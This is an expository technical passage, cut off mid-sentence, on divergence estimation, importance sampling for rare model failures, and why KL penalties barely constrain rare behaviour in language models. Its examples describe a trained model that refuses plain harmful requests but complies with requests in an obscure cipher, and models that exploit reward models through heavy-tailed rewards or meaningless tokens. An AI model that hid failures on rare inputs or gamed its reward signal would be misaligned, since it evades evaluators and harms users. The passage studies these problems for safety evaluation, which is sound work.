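Continuous variables have no finite k, so some other restriction has to take its place. A density can consist of any number of flat steps, and estimating its divergence from a uniform density is then as hard as estimating the entropy of a variable with that many values. *Minimax Optimal Estimation of KL Divergence for Continuous Distributions* limits how sharply the densities can curve and studies an estimator that compares the distances from each draw to its nearest neighbours in the two samples. The amount of data needed depends heavily on the number of dimensions, d. If the densities stop abruptly at the edges of an unknown region, halving the bias takes about 2^d times as much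 data, or about a million times as much in 20 dimensions. If they are smooth everywhere and have thin tails like the normal distribution, the factor in 20 dimensions is about 2,000. With the heavier tails of the Cauchy distribution, it is about four million. Nearly matching lower limits on the error show that no other method could do much better under the same assumptions.

### When the probabilities are known

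A language model assigns a probability to every text it could write, and its developer can compute that probability. To find the KL divergence between two models' predictions for the next token, the developer adds up 50,000 terms, one for each possible token. There are too many longer texts to add up this way, but the developer can estimate the divergence by drawing texts from the first model and averaging the logarithm of the ratio of the first model's probability to the second's.

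Known probabilities also make importance sampling possible. This method estimates the average of a quantity f under a target distribution p by drawing samples x from a proposal distribution q and averaging f(x)p(x)/q(x). The estimate is unbiased if q gives some probability to every outcome that contributes to the average, but a few samples with enormous density ratios p(x)/q(x) may determine it.

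Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, proved that the method needs about e^D draws, where D is D(p‖q). Let Y be a draw from p. With n = e^(D+t) draws from q, for any t ≥ 0, the average absolute error is at most

√E[f(Y)²] × {e^(−t/4) + 2√Pr(ln[p(Y)/q(Y)] > D + t/2)}.

With only n = e^(D−t) draws, the method can fail on the simplest possible task, estimating the average of the constant 1. The chance that the estimate reaches even 1 − δ is at most

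e^(−t/2) + Pr(ln[p(Y)/q(Y)] ≤ D − t/2)/(1 − δ).

Both bounds are small if t is large and the logarithm of the density ratio usually stays close to its average, D. Typical draws from p are then about e^D times as likely under p as under q, so by the missed-event formula, a sample of far fewer than e^D draws from q will probably contain none of them. The draws it does contain have density ratios close to zero, so the estimate is too low.

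The cut-off is sharp only on a logarithmic scale. Suppose the proposal is 100 tosses of a fair coin and the target is 100 tosses of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The divergence is 8.2 nats, which suggests about 3,700 draws. But the logarithm of the density ratio has a standard deviation of 3.9 nats, and e^3.9 is about 48, so the uncertainty is a factor of 48 in either direction. With 10,000 tosses, the divergence is 823 nats and the standard deviation is only 39, which is small relative to the divergence. The usual calculation, based on variance, gives about 2.8 million draws for 100 tosses, far more than necessary.

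### Rare events

An estimate of a small probability has to be accurate relative to its size, since an absolute error of 10^-6 is useless if the probability is itself 10^-6. Let A be the set of failing inputs, p(A) the failure probability, and p_A the distribution of inputs conditioned on failure. Chatterjee and Diaconis show that estimating p(A) with this relative accuracy takes about e^(D(p_A‖q)) draws from the sampling distribution q.

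If the evaluator tests ordinary inputs, q equals p and the divergence is ln(1/p(A)). The theorem then gives the familiar 1/p(A) draws, or a million for a failure probability of one in a million. With a proposal only 3 nats from p_A, the number falls to e^3, or about 20.

The method only starts to work at around 20 draws. Suppose that one draw in 20 from the proposal is a failing input and that failing inputs appear in the same relative proportions as under p_A. The divergence is then ln 20, or 3.0 nats, and 20 draws have a 36% chance of containing no failure. To reduce the typical relative error to 10%, the evaluator needs about 1,900 draws, compared with about a hundred million ordinary tests. The method reduces the number of tests by a factor of about 50,000 both at the 20-draw scale and at 10% error.

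Chatterjee and Diaconis give an example that greatly understates how well importance sampling works. They estimate the chance of at least 90 heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin, using a coin that lands heads 90% of the time as the proposal. They put the chance at about 7 × 10^-46 and the required number of draws at about 10^28, but the binomial probabilities add up to 1.5 × 10^-17. The divergence is 1.65 nats, so the required number of draws under the theorem is about five, compared with 6.5 × 10^16 for ordinary sampling.

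In *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) found that, as an event becomes ever rarer, the ratio of the importance-sampling estimate to the true probability approaches 1 if and only if p_A(Y)/(n q(Y)) approaches zero in probability, where Y is a draw from p_A. This means n must be much larger than the density ratio p_A/q at nearly all failing inputs, weighted by how often they occur. The condition settles the cases within the earlier theorem's margin of uncertainty.

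They also prove that a proposal's chance of producing a failure is at least e^−D(p_A‖q). A proposal 3 nats from the conditional distribution therefore produces a failure at least about 5% of the time. The reverse does not hold, because a proposal can produce many failures and still give a wrong estimate if it keeps producing the same kind.

When the inputs follow a normal distribution and failure means that some weighted sum of them exceeds a high threshold, the best normal proposal stays about 0.42 nats from the distribution of inputs conditional on failure, however rare the failure. But finding this proposal requires knowing which weighted sum matters, and unless the evaluator's estimate of the weights becomes ever more exact, the divergence grows without limit as the failure becomes rarer. Beh and colleagues also conjecture that ordinary sampling, once there are enough draws for it to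 work, may converge faster than sampling from this proposal, whose density ratios are occasionally extremely large.

### Coverage

Two proposals at the same KL divergence from a target can need very different numbers of draws. Suppose four fifths of a model's failures come from blunt requests that the proposal produces often, and one fifth come from requests in a cipher that it almost never produces. If the logarithm of the density ratio is near zero for the first group and 15 for the second, the divergence is 3 nats. A few dozen draws will find the blunt requests but give an estimate 20% too low. Finding the requests in cipher takes about e^15 draws, or three million.

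*Partition Function Estimation under Bounded f-Divergence* (Block and Shetty, 2026) replaces the average with a measure of this tail. Its coverage function, Cov_M, is the probability under the target that the density ratio is at least M, so a small value means good coverage. In the example, Cov_M is 20% for any M between a small number and e^15. Integrated coverage, ICov_M, is the area under this function from 0 to M. It equals the average density ratio under the target, with every ratio above M counted as M.

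Their theorem is about estimating an unknown normalising constant, the number that makes a set of weights sum to one. A failure probability is such a constant, because it is the only unknown in p_A once the evaluator can recognise failures and compute p(x)/q(x). If M is large enough that ICov_M/M is at most about ε, then about M/ε draws are enough to estimate the constant within a relative error ε. For some targets, no method can manage with fewer, up to constant factors. In ordinary testing, the density ratio is 1/p(A) on every failing input, so M is 1/(p(A)ε) and the test needs about 1/(p(A)ε²) draws. With a failure probability of 10^-6 and an error of 10%, this again gives a hundred million.

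If the evaluator knows only that the KL divergence is at most D, the guarantee is much weaker. About e^(cD/ε)/ε draws are enough, where c is a constant, and Block and Shetty construct targets that need a number of draws exponential in D/ε. This is because a share ε of the target can have a log density ratio of D/ε nats without raising the average above D. With D = 3 nats and ε = 10%, that log ratio is 30 nats, and e^30 is about 10^13. The figure of 20 draws therefore depends on the density ratio being fairly even across the failing inputs.

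Evaluators who mainly want to avoid underestimating a risk need fewer draws. Block and Shetty describe an estimator, based on a high quantile of the weights, that is unlikely to fall below 1 − ε times the true value but may exceed it by a factor of M. It needs about M/ε draws for any M at which Cov_M is below about ε. If the density ratio never exceeds 20 and ε is 10%, the estimator needs about 200 draws instead of 2,000.

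Producing examples of failures also takes fewer draws than measuring how often they occur. The evaluator needs only about M ln(1/ε) draws from the proposal to produce a sample from a distribution within ε of the target, again with Cov_M below about ε. For a density ratio of at most 20 and an ε of 1%, that is roughly 90 draws, while an estimate with a 1% error takes about 200,000. A developer may therefore get a representative set of failures for training long before anyone can accurately estimate how common they are.

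### Estimating the divergence from the weights

The number of draws depends on a divergence, so an evaluator might try to estimate the divergence from the same draws. Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*, study a simple way to do this. Divide each density ratio by the sum of all n ratios, so that the resulting weights w_i sum to one, and compute

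Σ w_i ln(n w_i).

The estimate is zero if all weights are equal and ln n if one draw has all the weight. The normalising constant cancels, so it is not needed. Phan and colleagues prove that the estimate's average exceeds the true divergence D(p‖q) by less than ln 2 (0.69 nats) for every sample size. They assume only that the divergence is finite and that the two distributions have the same possible outcomes. Their numerical search suggests that the largest possible excess is closer to 0.15 nats.

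Subtracting 0.69 nats and a margin for sampling error from the estimate's average over many separate batches therefore gives a valid lower bound on the divergence. With a thousand batches of a thousand draws, a margin of 0.33 nats is enough for 99% confidence. However, the estimate can fall short of the divergence by any amount. A batch of a thousand draws can never give more than 6.9 nats, even if the true value is 100.

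The same calculation can give an upper bound when the developer controls how outputs are selected. In Soft Best-of-N, a language model writes N answers, a reward function scores them, and the system picks one at random, favoring higher-scoring ones. No answer can become more than N times as likely as before. This limit on the density ratio makes a finite upper bound possible, and the divergence of the new output distribution from the original model is at most ln N. Phan and colleagues show that the average of their estimate is also an upper bound, and usually a tighter one. In their simulations, averaging 16 batches was enough for a reliable bound.

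### What a safety evaluator can check

The size of a vocabulary is known, and the density ratio of any given text under two language models can be computed. The probabilities of logged requests from real users are unknown, so anyone comparing these requests with test inputs has to assume a limit u on the density ratio, or some degree of smoothness, and the data cannot confirm either assumption. The estimator of Han and colleagues does not need k or u as inputs, but its error cannot be known without them.

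Importance sampling depends crucially on the proposal covering the failures, and the draws are a poor guide to whether it does. Many practitioners estimate the variance from their sample and stop when it is small. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that, for any tolerance, there is a sample size, the same for every problem, by which this test is likely to be passed, even if the problem needs far more draws. The sample size in their proof is astronomically large, but in a simulation with the fair coin and the 70% coin, samples of ordinary size also passed the test when they were too small.

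They propose checking what share of the total weight belongs to the largest single weight. A large share is a clear sign that the estimate is unreliable. A small share is encouraging in many natural problems, but they give a counterexample. Suppose the proposal picks uniformly from a million prompts, while the target gives half its probability to one of them and spreads the rest evenly. A thousand draws will almost certainly miss that prompt. Every draw then has a density ratio of one half, so the largest share is only one in a thousand. The estimate of Phan and colleagues is zero, although the true divergence is 6.2 nats.

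If the probabilities are fully known, averaging the density ratios can reveal this error. The average should be 1, and here it is one half. But the check works only when the missing part of the target is substantial. If the missing prompts are the failing ones and make up a millionth of normal inputs, the average is 0.999999, and sampling error hides the difference.

An evaluator can still get a lower bound on the failure probability without trusting the proposal. The estimate is never negative and is correct on average, so the chance that it exceeds 20 times the true failure probability is at most 5%. Dividing the estimate by 20 therefore gives a 95% lower bound, whatever the proposal has missed.

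An upper bound on the failure probability is harder to get. The evaluator can draw one input in ten from the ordinary distribution and use the other nine to search for failures. The density ratio p(x)/q(x) then never exceeds 10, so if n draws produce no failure, the failure probability is below 30/n with 95% confidence. But n/10 ordinary tests without a failure would give the same bound. The search may well find failures that ordinary tests would miss, but when it finds none, it lowers the bound only if the evaluator assumes something about how well the search covers the failures that exist.

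## Why a small average divergence leaves rare inputs unconstrained

Suppose a developer starts from a safe reference model, trains it further, and knows the exact KL divergence of the new model from the reference model. Even if that divergence is only 0.01 nats, a failure that occurred once in a million uses of the reference model could occur about once in 640 uses of the new one.

### The bound for a single event

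Merging outcomes never increases a KL divergence, a fact known as the data-processing inequality. Merge all outcomes into two, "the event happened" and "it did not". If the event has probability b under the reference model q and a under the trained model p, then

a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln[(1 − a)/(1 − b)] ≤ D(p‖q).

| KL divergence (nats) | Highest a if b = 10^-6 | Highest a if b = 10^-9 |
|---|---|---|
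| 0.001 | 0.00023 | 0.0001 |
| 0.01 | 0.0016 | 0.0008 |
| 0.1 | 0.012 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 0.095 | 0.059 |

A trained model can reach these values exactly. To do so, it has to multiply the probability of every outcome in the event by the same factor and shrink all other probabilities in proportion, because merging outcomes then does not reduce the divergence.

The limit is loose because the formula multiplies the logarithm by a. Making an event 1,600 times as likely changes the log density ratio by 7.4 nats, but only on 0.16% of the trained model's outcomes. Starting from a much rarer event helps little, as the last column shows. The limit is much tighter for common events, since at 0.01 nats an event with a probability of 50% can rise only to about 57%. To guarantee that the probability of a one-in-a-million event at most doubles, the developer would need a divergence below 0.0000004 nats. Limiting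 the divergence in the other direction, D(q‖p), is even less effective, since 0.01 nats would then let that event's probability rise to about 0.01.

Removing a rare failure also adds very little divergence. A model that never produces the one-in-a-million event, and is otherwise unchanged, has a divergence of only a millionth of a nat from the reference model. A limit on KL divergence therefore does little to stop training from introducing rare failures or removing existing ones.

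Ordinary training can produce the worst case in the table. Developers often train a language model to maximise a score minus λ times its KL divergence from the reference model, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The model that maximises this objective multiplies the reference model's probability of each output by e^(score/λ), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses a case where the scores come from an automated judge that is wrong only about rare outputs. Good outputs have a true value of 0 and bad ones −1, but the judge gives good outputs 0 and bad ones a positive score.

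Let that score be 1, and let the reference model produce bad outputs with probability 10^-6. The judge's mean squared error on the reference model's outputs is then 0.000004, so it looks almost perfect. With λ = 0.136, the best model under the judge produces bad outputs with probability 0.0016, at a divergence of only 0.01 nats, which would not look alarming. With λ = 0.072, about half of the best model's outputs are bad, but the divergence is over 6 nats, which a developer would probably notice.

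### Averaging over inputs

The KL divergence in a language model's training objective is usually calculated between the two models' distributions over answers to each prompt, then averaged over prompts. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) analyses this version. A divergence of 50 nats on one prompt in a million adds only 50/1,000,000 = 0.00005 nats to the average.

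By the identity for conditioning on an event, a change of 50 nats is enough to make certain an answer that the reference model would give with probability e^−50, or about 2 × 10^-22. A trained model could therefore refuse dangerous requests in plain English exactly as before, but comply every time with requests in some obscure cipher. If the average divergence is limited to 0.01 nats, the model's behaviour could still change this much on one prompt in 5,000, and an attacker could send such prompts far more often.

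A developer could instead require a small divergence on every prompt separately. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) states the constraint in this form. This rules out the 50-nat change, but the single-event bound still allows the probability of a harmful answer to rise from 10^-6 to 0.0016 on every prompt. The developer also can't check the constraint on every prompt that a user might write.

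One reasonable objection to the cipher example is that the best possible model under the penalised objective makes the same trade-off on a rare prompt as on a common one, because the prompt's weight is the same in the average score and the average penalty, and so cancels. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) points out that if all scores lie between 0 and R, this model's density ratio on any answer is at most about e^(R/λ). But this limit can be very large. For R = 1 and λ = 0.05, it is e^20, or about 485 million. It also applies only to the exact optimum, which real training may not approach on prompts it never includes.

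### The worst score among N inputs

Evaluators sometimes give each input a continuous risk score that measures how close the model comes to failing on it. They can then look at the one-in-N worst score, which one input in N exceeds. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) fine-tune models to make forecasts of such scores more accurate. Their Proposition 5 shows that the one-in-N worst score can differ between the test and deployment distributions even when the divergence between them is small.

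Let G be any gap, however large, and κ any tolerance, however small. For every sufficiently large N, there are continuous distributions of testing and deployment scores such that the KL divergence of deployment from testing is at most κ, but the one-in-N worst score is at least G higher in deployment. The 1-Wasserstein distance, the average distance scores have to move to turn one distribution into the other, is also at most κ.

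The proof constructs such a pair:

1. In testing, scores follow an exponential distribution, so the share of inputs with a score above t is e^−t. The one-in-N worst score is ln N.
2. In deployment, a share 2/N of inputs comes from a copy of this distribution shifted upwards by c = ln N + G. The rest are as before.
3. At least 2/N of deployment inputs now score above c, so the one-in-N worst score is at least c, which is G higher than in testing.
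4. Below c, the density ratio of deployment to testing is slightly less than 1. Above c, it is at most 1 + 2e^G. At most 3/N of deployment inputs score above c, so the KL divergence is at most (3/N) ln(1 + 2e^G).

With G fixed, this bound goes to zero as N grows. The Wasserstein distance is at most 2(ln N + G)/N, which also goes to zero.

Take N = 1 million and G = 10. In testing, one input in a million scores above 13.8. In deployment, the one-in-a-million score is at least 23.8, a level that only one in 22 billion test inputs would exceed. Yet the KL divergence is at most 0.00003 nats and the Wasserstein distance at most 0.00005. Raising G from 10 to 100 raises the bound on the KL divergence to only 0.0003 nats.

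This result rules out a guarantee that covers all deployment sizes and relies only on a small KL divergence or Wasserstein distance. Schwarzer and Niekum state two limits on it. First, an evaluator can still make a safe forecast by being arbitrarily conservative, although the forecast might be too high to be useful. Second, the result does not imply that every forecasting method fails at a fixed deployment size. The proof chooses the distributions after N, so a pair that behaves badly at a million inputs may be harmless at a thousand.

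### Unbounded reward at almost no cost

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the score comes from a reward model, which developers train on people's judgements of pairs of answers. The KL penalty is supposed to limit the damage from the reward model's errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the penalty cannot do this if the reward is heavy-tailed. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

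A distribution is heavy-tailed if, for every positive s, the probability of a value above x eventually falls more slowly than e^(−sx) as x grows. If the reward under the reference model is heavy-tailed and has a finite mean, then for any target M and any ε > 0, some distribution of outputs has an average reward above M and a KL divergence from the reference model below ε.

The construction again scales up a rare event, raising the total probability of rewards above a high threshold t from its original value T to C/t, for some constant C. Each of these rewards is at least t, so together they add at least about C to the average. The divergence from the original distribution is at most about (C/t) ln(1/T). For a heavy-tailed reward, ln(1/T) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence goes to zero as t increases.

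For example, suppose the probability of a reward above x is 1/x³ for x ≥ 1, which gives an average of 1.5. If we raise the probability of a reward above a million from 10^-18 to 10^-4, the average reward rises by about 150, while the divergence from the original distribution is 0.003 nats. Raising the probability of a reward above a billion to 10^-7 gives the same gain with a divergence of only 0.000005 nats. If the probability of a reward above x were e^−x instead, this method would need a divergence of about C nats to raise the average by C.

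The Donsker-Varadhan formula gives the highest possible value of the penalised objective as λ ln E_q[e^(r/λ)], where r is the reward. For a heavy-tailed reward, the expectation is infinite for every λ, so a stronger penalty does not make the maximum finite.

The theorem applies to language models under two further conditions: each step appends a token, and the reward depends only on the finished text. Ordinary text generation meets both. Kwa and colleagues write the reward as true utility plus error. If utility is light-tailed (not heavy-tailed), any gain in average utility over the reference model vanishes as the KL divergence approaches zero. If the error makes the reward heavy-tailed, the measured reward can meanwhile grow without limit. Utility and error need not be independent. But the theorem proves only that such models exist, and training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think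 training would more likely increase both reward and divergence.

They agree that a bounded or light-tailed reward prevents the unbounded gain. With a light-tailed reward, the possible gain goes to zero as the divergence does. If the reward is normally distributed, a divergence of 0.01 nats can raise its average by at most 0.14 standard deviations. They tested two reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, and found their rewards broadly consistent with light tails, although one test on random text was ambiguous. A search for token sequences with unusually high reward found none that would make the construction work. Using the best sequence 1% of the time would add 13 nats of divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

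Tests on ordinary text may be inconclusive, because training can search for unusual text. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to exploit a newer reward model with 8 billion parameters by sending it meaningless token sequences. Under a KL penalty, the upper tail of the rewards became heavier than a normal distribution's. Capping rewards can also cause errors. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, a trading system with capped rewards has no incentive to limit the size of a huge loss.

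More importantly for safety, a bounded reward does not remove the single-event problem, because it limits how much a model can gain from a rare bad output but does not by itself limit how often the model produces one. In the example from Dandapanthula and colleagues, the flawed judge gives only scores of 0 and 1, and bad outputs still become 1,600 times as likely at a divergence of 0.01 nats.

### Divergences that constrain rare events

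KL divergence averages the logarithm of the density ratio, so even an enormous ratio counts for little if it is rare. Other divergences give large ratios more weight. The chi-squared divergence, χ², is the average density ratio over draws from p, minus one. (Huang and colleagues define it with an extra factor of one half.) The Rényi divergence of order α, for α > 1, is

R_α = ln E_p[(p(x)/q(x))^(α−1)] / (α − 1).

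The Rényi divergence of order α never decreases as α grows. It approaches KL divergence as α approaches 1, equals ln(1 + χ²) at α = 2, and approaches M, the maximum log density ratio, as α goes to infinity.

The data-processing inequality holds for all of these, so merging outcomes gives a bound for each. In this table, each divergence has a limit of 0.01:

| Divergence | Constraint on a | Highest a if b = 10^-6 | Highest a if b = 10^-9 |
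|---|---|---|---|
| KL | a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln[(1 − a)/(1 − b)] ≤ D | 1.6 × 10^-3 | 8 × 10^-4 |
| Chi-squared | (a − b)² ≤ χ² b(1 − b) | 1.0 × 10^-4 | 3.2 × 10^-6 |
| Rényi, α = 10 | a^α b^(1−α) + (1 − a)^α (1 − b)^(1−α) ≤ e^((α−1)R_α) | 3.1 × 10^-6 | 6.3 × 10^-9 |
| Maximum log ratio | a ≤ e^M b | 1.01 × 10^-6 | 1.01 × 10^-9 |

Bounding the chi-squared divergence also limits gains from heavy-tailed rewards. The average reward can rise by at most σ√χ², where σ is the reward's standard deviation under the reference model. In the example with tail 1/x³, σ is 0.87, so a chi-squared divergence of 0.01 allows a gain of at most 0.09, whereas a KL divergence of 0.003 nats allowed a gain of 150. Zhang and colleagues prove that bounding any Rényi divergence with α > 1 keeps the gain finite if the tail falls at least as fast as e^(−x^θ), up to scale, for some θ > 0. But their bound on the gain does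 not shrink to zero as the divergence does.

Huang and colleagues propose adding a chi-squared term to the KL penalty. The density ratio of the best possible model is then at most about 1 + R/λ, up to a constant factor. With R = 1 and λ = 0.05, that is around 21, compared with 485 million under the KL penalty alone. In experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards, Zhang and colleagues found that quality, as judged by a second reward model, rose and then collapsed under a KL penalty but levelled off under Rényi penalties. They used the same penalty weight throughout, and a Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than the KL divergence, so part of the improvement may come from a stronger penalty.

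Averaging over inputs also weakens the chi-squared limit, though much less. The 50-nat change on one prompt in a million, which added 0.00005 nats to the KL divergence, would add about 5 × 10^15 to the chi-squared divergence. But an average chi-squared divergence of 0.01 still permits a density ratio of about 10,000 on such a prompt, so an answer with a probability of one in ten thousand could become certain. A chi-squared limit also doesn't rule out Schwarzer and Niekum's construction, because its chi-squared divergence is about 4e^G/N, which is 0.09 in the numerical case and goes to zero as N grows. Any Rényi divergence of finite order also goes to zero, but the maximum log ratio stays at ln(1 + 2e^G), or 10.7 for G = 10, however large N is.

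Schwarzer and Niekum prove a positive result under a condition of this kind. Suppose that, for every level above some threshold, the share of deployment inputs scoring higher than that level is at most ρ times the share of test inputs that do. Then, if the one-in-N worst score in deployment is above the threshold, it is no higher than the one-in-ρN worst score in testing. In the numerical case, ρ is about 44,000, so the evaluator would have to forecast the worst score among 44 billion test inputs.

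These divergences are harder to estimate because they depend heavily on rare outcomes. Suppose the developer compares the two models' probabilities on 100,000 random prompts. The sample will probably miss the one-in-a-million prompts with the 50-nat change. Missing them lowers the KL estimate by only 0.00005 nats, but the chi-squared estimate may be close to zero when the true value is 5 × 10^15. An accurate chi-squared estimate requires a sample that includes these prompts, which takes about as many random prompts as finding the failure directly. The maximum log ratio is even harder to estimate, because the largest ratio in a sample is only a lower limit on the true maximum, and there are far too many possible texts to check.

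A developer can sometimes limit the density ratio by design, without estimating it. Best-of-N sampling, which returns the highest-scoring of N answers, can make no answer more than N times as likely, on any prompt and with any reward model. Soft Best-of-N has the same limit. With N = 16, a failure with a probability of one in a million can rise to at most 16 in a million. By a formula in Zhang and colleagues, the KL divergence from the reference model may be as high as 1.8 nats, and a developer who knew only that figure could not rule out a failure probability of 16%.

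## How many examples it takes to learn about rare inputs

Several common training methods estimate a divergence as a by-product, so the limits on measuring divergences might also limit training.

### Alignment training as divergence estimation

Developers often train language models on people's preferences between answers. Haldar, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise*, show that popular methods of this kind, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, in effect estimate the divergence between the distributions of aligned answers (safe or preferred ones) and unaligned answers. They use this result to design KLDO, a new method based on KL divergence.

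Haldar, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *f-GRPO & Beyond*, restate the result in formulas. Each answer y to a prompt x gets a score

r = β ln[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)],

where π is the model in training, π_ref is the reference model and β is a positive constant. For KL divergence, training minimises

E₋[e^(r−1)] − E₊[r],

where E₊ and E₋ are averages over aligned and unaligned answers. This raises the scores of aligned answers and lowers the others. With unlimited data and a model that can represent the best scores, the smallest possible value is minus the KL divergence of the aligned answers from the unaligned ones. The formula is a close relative of the Donsker-Varadhan formula and is just as sensitive to rare outcomes with very high scores.

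*Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* takes a similar approach and derives a family of training losses from the task of matching a ratio of probabilities. The family includes direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward model.

Without assumptions, the final training loss on N examples of each kind cannot certify a divergence of more than about ln N nats. But the developer wants a model that behaves well, and a large divergence can make that easier. Suppose some measurement of a prompt is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and its mean is 0 for safe prompts and 20 for harmful ones. The divergence is 200 nats, but ten examples of each kind could certify at most 2.3. Yet a threshold halfway between the two sample averages would almost certainly misclassify fewer than one prompt in 10^18. That figure depends on the measurement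 being normally distributed. Even if it isn't, the developer could test the threshold on 3,000 new prompts and, if it made no mistakes, conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.1%.

The later paper by Haldar and colleagues contains a more extreme case, f-GRPO. This is a variant of GRPO, a training method that samples several answers to each prompt and makes those with above-average reward more likely. The variant estimates the divergence between above-average and below-average answers. These two groups do not overlap, so their KL divergence is infinite, and no one could certify it from a sample. But Haldar and colleagues prove that, with unlimited sampled answers per prompt, the average reward rises in every round until the model gives only the highest-reward answers. In their experiments on mathematical reasoning, f-GRPO improved on GRPO.

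Learning is hard when two different possibilities would produce nearly the same training data. For example, prompts in a rare cipher barely affect the training loss, if the data include any. Haldar and colleagues found that alignment training separates safe prompts from harmful ones in a model's internal representations, and that examples of compliance and refusal produce a stronger separation than ordinary preference data. But the separation could be strong on average and still be absent for prompts in the cipher.

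### Two worlds that differ on one region

Suppose that requests in a certain cipher make up a share p of all requests. In world A they are harmless puzzles, and the right response is to answer. In world B they ask for dangerous help, and the right response is to refuse. The two worlds are otherwise identical. A learner receives n random requests, each with the right response, and does not know which world it is in. Whatever the learning method, in at least one of the worlds the learner will respond wrongly to a given cipher request with probability at least

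(1 − p)^n / 2.

The proof uses the training sets that contain no cipher request, which have total probability (1 − p)^n. Each is equally likely in both worlds, and after training on it the learner refuses the cipher request with the same probability s in both. Refusing is wrong in world A and answering is wrong in world B, so the chances of error are s and 1 − s, which add up to 1. Over all training sets, the error probabilities in the two worlds therefore add up to at least (1 − p)^n, and the larger one is at least half of that.

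Statisticians call this argument Le Cam's method. *Sample Average Approximation for Distributionally Robust Optimization with φ-divergences* (Li, 2026) uses it to prove the same bound for an estimation problem in which a bad outcome has probability p in one world and zero in the other. If n is at most 1/(2p), any estimator has at least a one-in-four chance of a large error.

The bound is exact for the cipher problem. Suppose a learner copies the right response if it has seen a cipher request and tosses a coin if it hasn't. Its probability of error is (1 − p)^n/2 in both worlds. With p = 10^-6, this probability is 45% after 100,000 random examples, 18% after a million and 2.5% after three million. Reducing it to 1% takes 3.9 million examples.

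This also gives a lower bound on the failure probability over all requests, counting any wrong response as a failure. An error on cipher requests adds p to the failure probability, so the average failure probability in the worse world is at least p(1 − p)^n/2. This bound is largest when p is about 1/n, where it is about 0.18/n. So no learning method can guarantee an average failure probability below 0.18/n in every world. After a million random examples, the bound is about one in 5 million.

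The minimum failure probability is higher if there are many such regions and none gives any information about the others. With 1,000 regions of probability 10^-6 each, a million random examples miss about 368 of them. A learner that guesses on those gets about half of them (184) wrong, so its failure probability is about 1.8 in 10,000.

### What happens without each assumption

The calculation assumes that training examples come from the same distribution as ordinary requests. If they come from a source where a fraction s of requests are in the cipher, the bound becomes (1 − s)^n/2. For example, if one in a thousand requests from a team of testers is in the cipher, 3,000 of their requests reduce the bound to 2.5%. Reaching the same bound with ordinary requests would take three million of them.

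If every example is in the cipher, s is 1 and the bound is zero after a single example. This is too optimistic for a real region, where some cipher requests may be harmful and others not. Applying the two-world argument again inside the region, with m random examples of cipher requests, gives a floor of about 0.18/m on the error rate among cipher requests, or 0.04% for 500 examples. This floor doesn't depend on the probability p, so it is the same whether the cipher makes up one request in a thousand or one in a trillion.

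The argument also assumes that ordinary requests provide no information about the cipher. If the model can decode the cipher, and the right response is always the same as for the decoded text, then one of the two worlds is ruled out and the model may need no cipher examples. But random data without cipher requests cannot confirm that the right responses match, because such data look the same whether or not they do. If the model confidently assumes a match and is wrong, it does worse than a coin toss, and its error probability may be as high as (1 − p)^n, twice the bound.

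Being able to choose its examples doesn't help a learner much unless it has some information about where the failures are. Suppose requests fall into a million equally likely types and the model fails on one of them. A learner that tries the types in arbitrary order needs half a million attempts on average, which is not much better than random sampling. If it knows that the failure involves one of 50 ciphers, 50 attempts are enough. Adversarial training depends on such clues, for example how close the model comes to failing on similar inputs.

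Finally, the bound treats the two errors as equally bad. A learner that refuses every request unlike those in its training data never gives dangerous help in world B. In world A it refuses to solve some puzzles, which does little harm. The floor of 0.18/n applies to both kinds of error together, and a cautious default can make nearly all of them harmless. This works only if the model can recognise unfamiliar requests and has a safe way to respond to them, which a system controlling a vehicle in traffic may not have.

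### The Alignment Trap

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) makes the much stronger claim that safe AI through machine learning is logically impossible. Two of its theorems are about the amount of data.

Theorem 5.6 states that training a system to be safe against a type of disaster with probability p takes more than 1/p independent real-world samples. Yao only sketches a proof, arguing that the sample must be this large to have a high probability of containing the event. This is roughly right for random sampling, but it applies to learning only under the assumptions of the two-world bound, which the theorem does not mention.

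Yao adds that the millions of samples needed for a one-in-a-million disaster are often practically impossible to get. This is doubtful for rare inputs, because a large service may receive many one-in-a-million requests every day, but it is a serious point about real disasters, since nobody can wait for a hundred deadly accidents to learn from them. However, a developer can often train on the input that would lead to a disaster without causing one, for example by writing a request for a dangerous recipe and pairing it with a refusal.

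Yao's central argument is similarly that people use machine learning because they cannot write down every rule, yet teaching a rule takes comprehensive examples, which only someone who already knew the rule in every context could supply. This assumes that a model learns a rule only where examples cover it. If that were true, a model could not respond sensibly to a sentence it had never seen. Models generalise unreliably from ordinary to rare inputs, but proving impossibility would require showing that they always fail to do so.

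Yao also argues that society will require error rates of 10^-9 or less from high-impact systems, and that even at that rate, a system making 1,000 decisions a second would fail catastrophically every 11.6 days. By the two-world bound, guaranteeing an average failure probability of 10^-9 takes at least 184 million random examples. Having people label them all would be expensive but far from impossible. With many unlinked regions, the minimum grows in proportion to their number, reaching hundreds of trillions of examples for a million regions.

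Theorem 5.7 claims a floor that no finite amount of data can remove. It relies on PAC-Bayes theory, which David McAllester, an author of the ln N theorem, developed in the 1990s. The theory compares a prior P, a distribution over possible models chosen before seeing any data, with a posterior Q, a distribution chosen afterwards. Let the risk of a model be its average loss on new inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1. A standard form of the inequality states that, with probability at least 1 − δ over n independent examples, every Q satisfies

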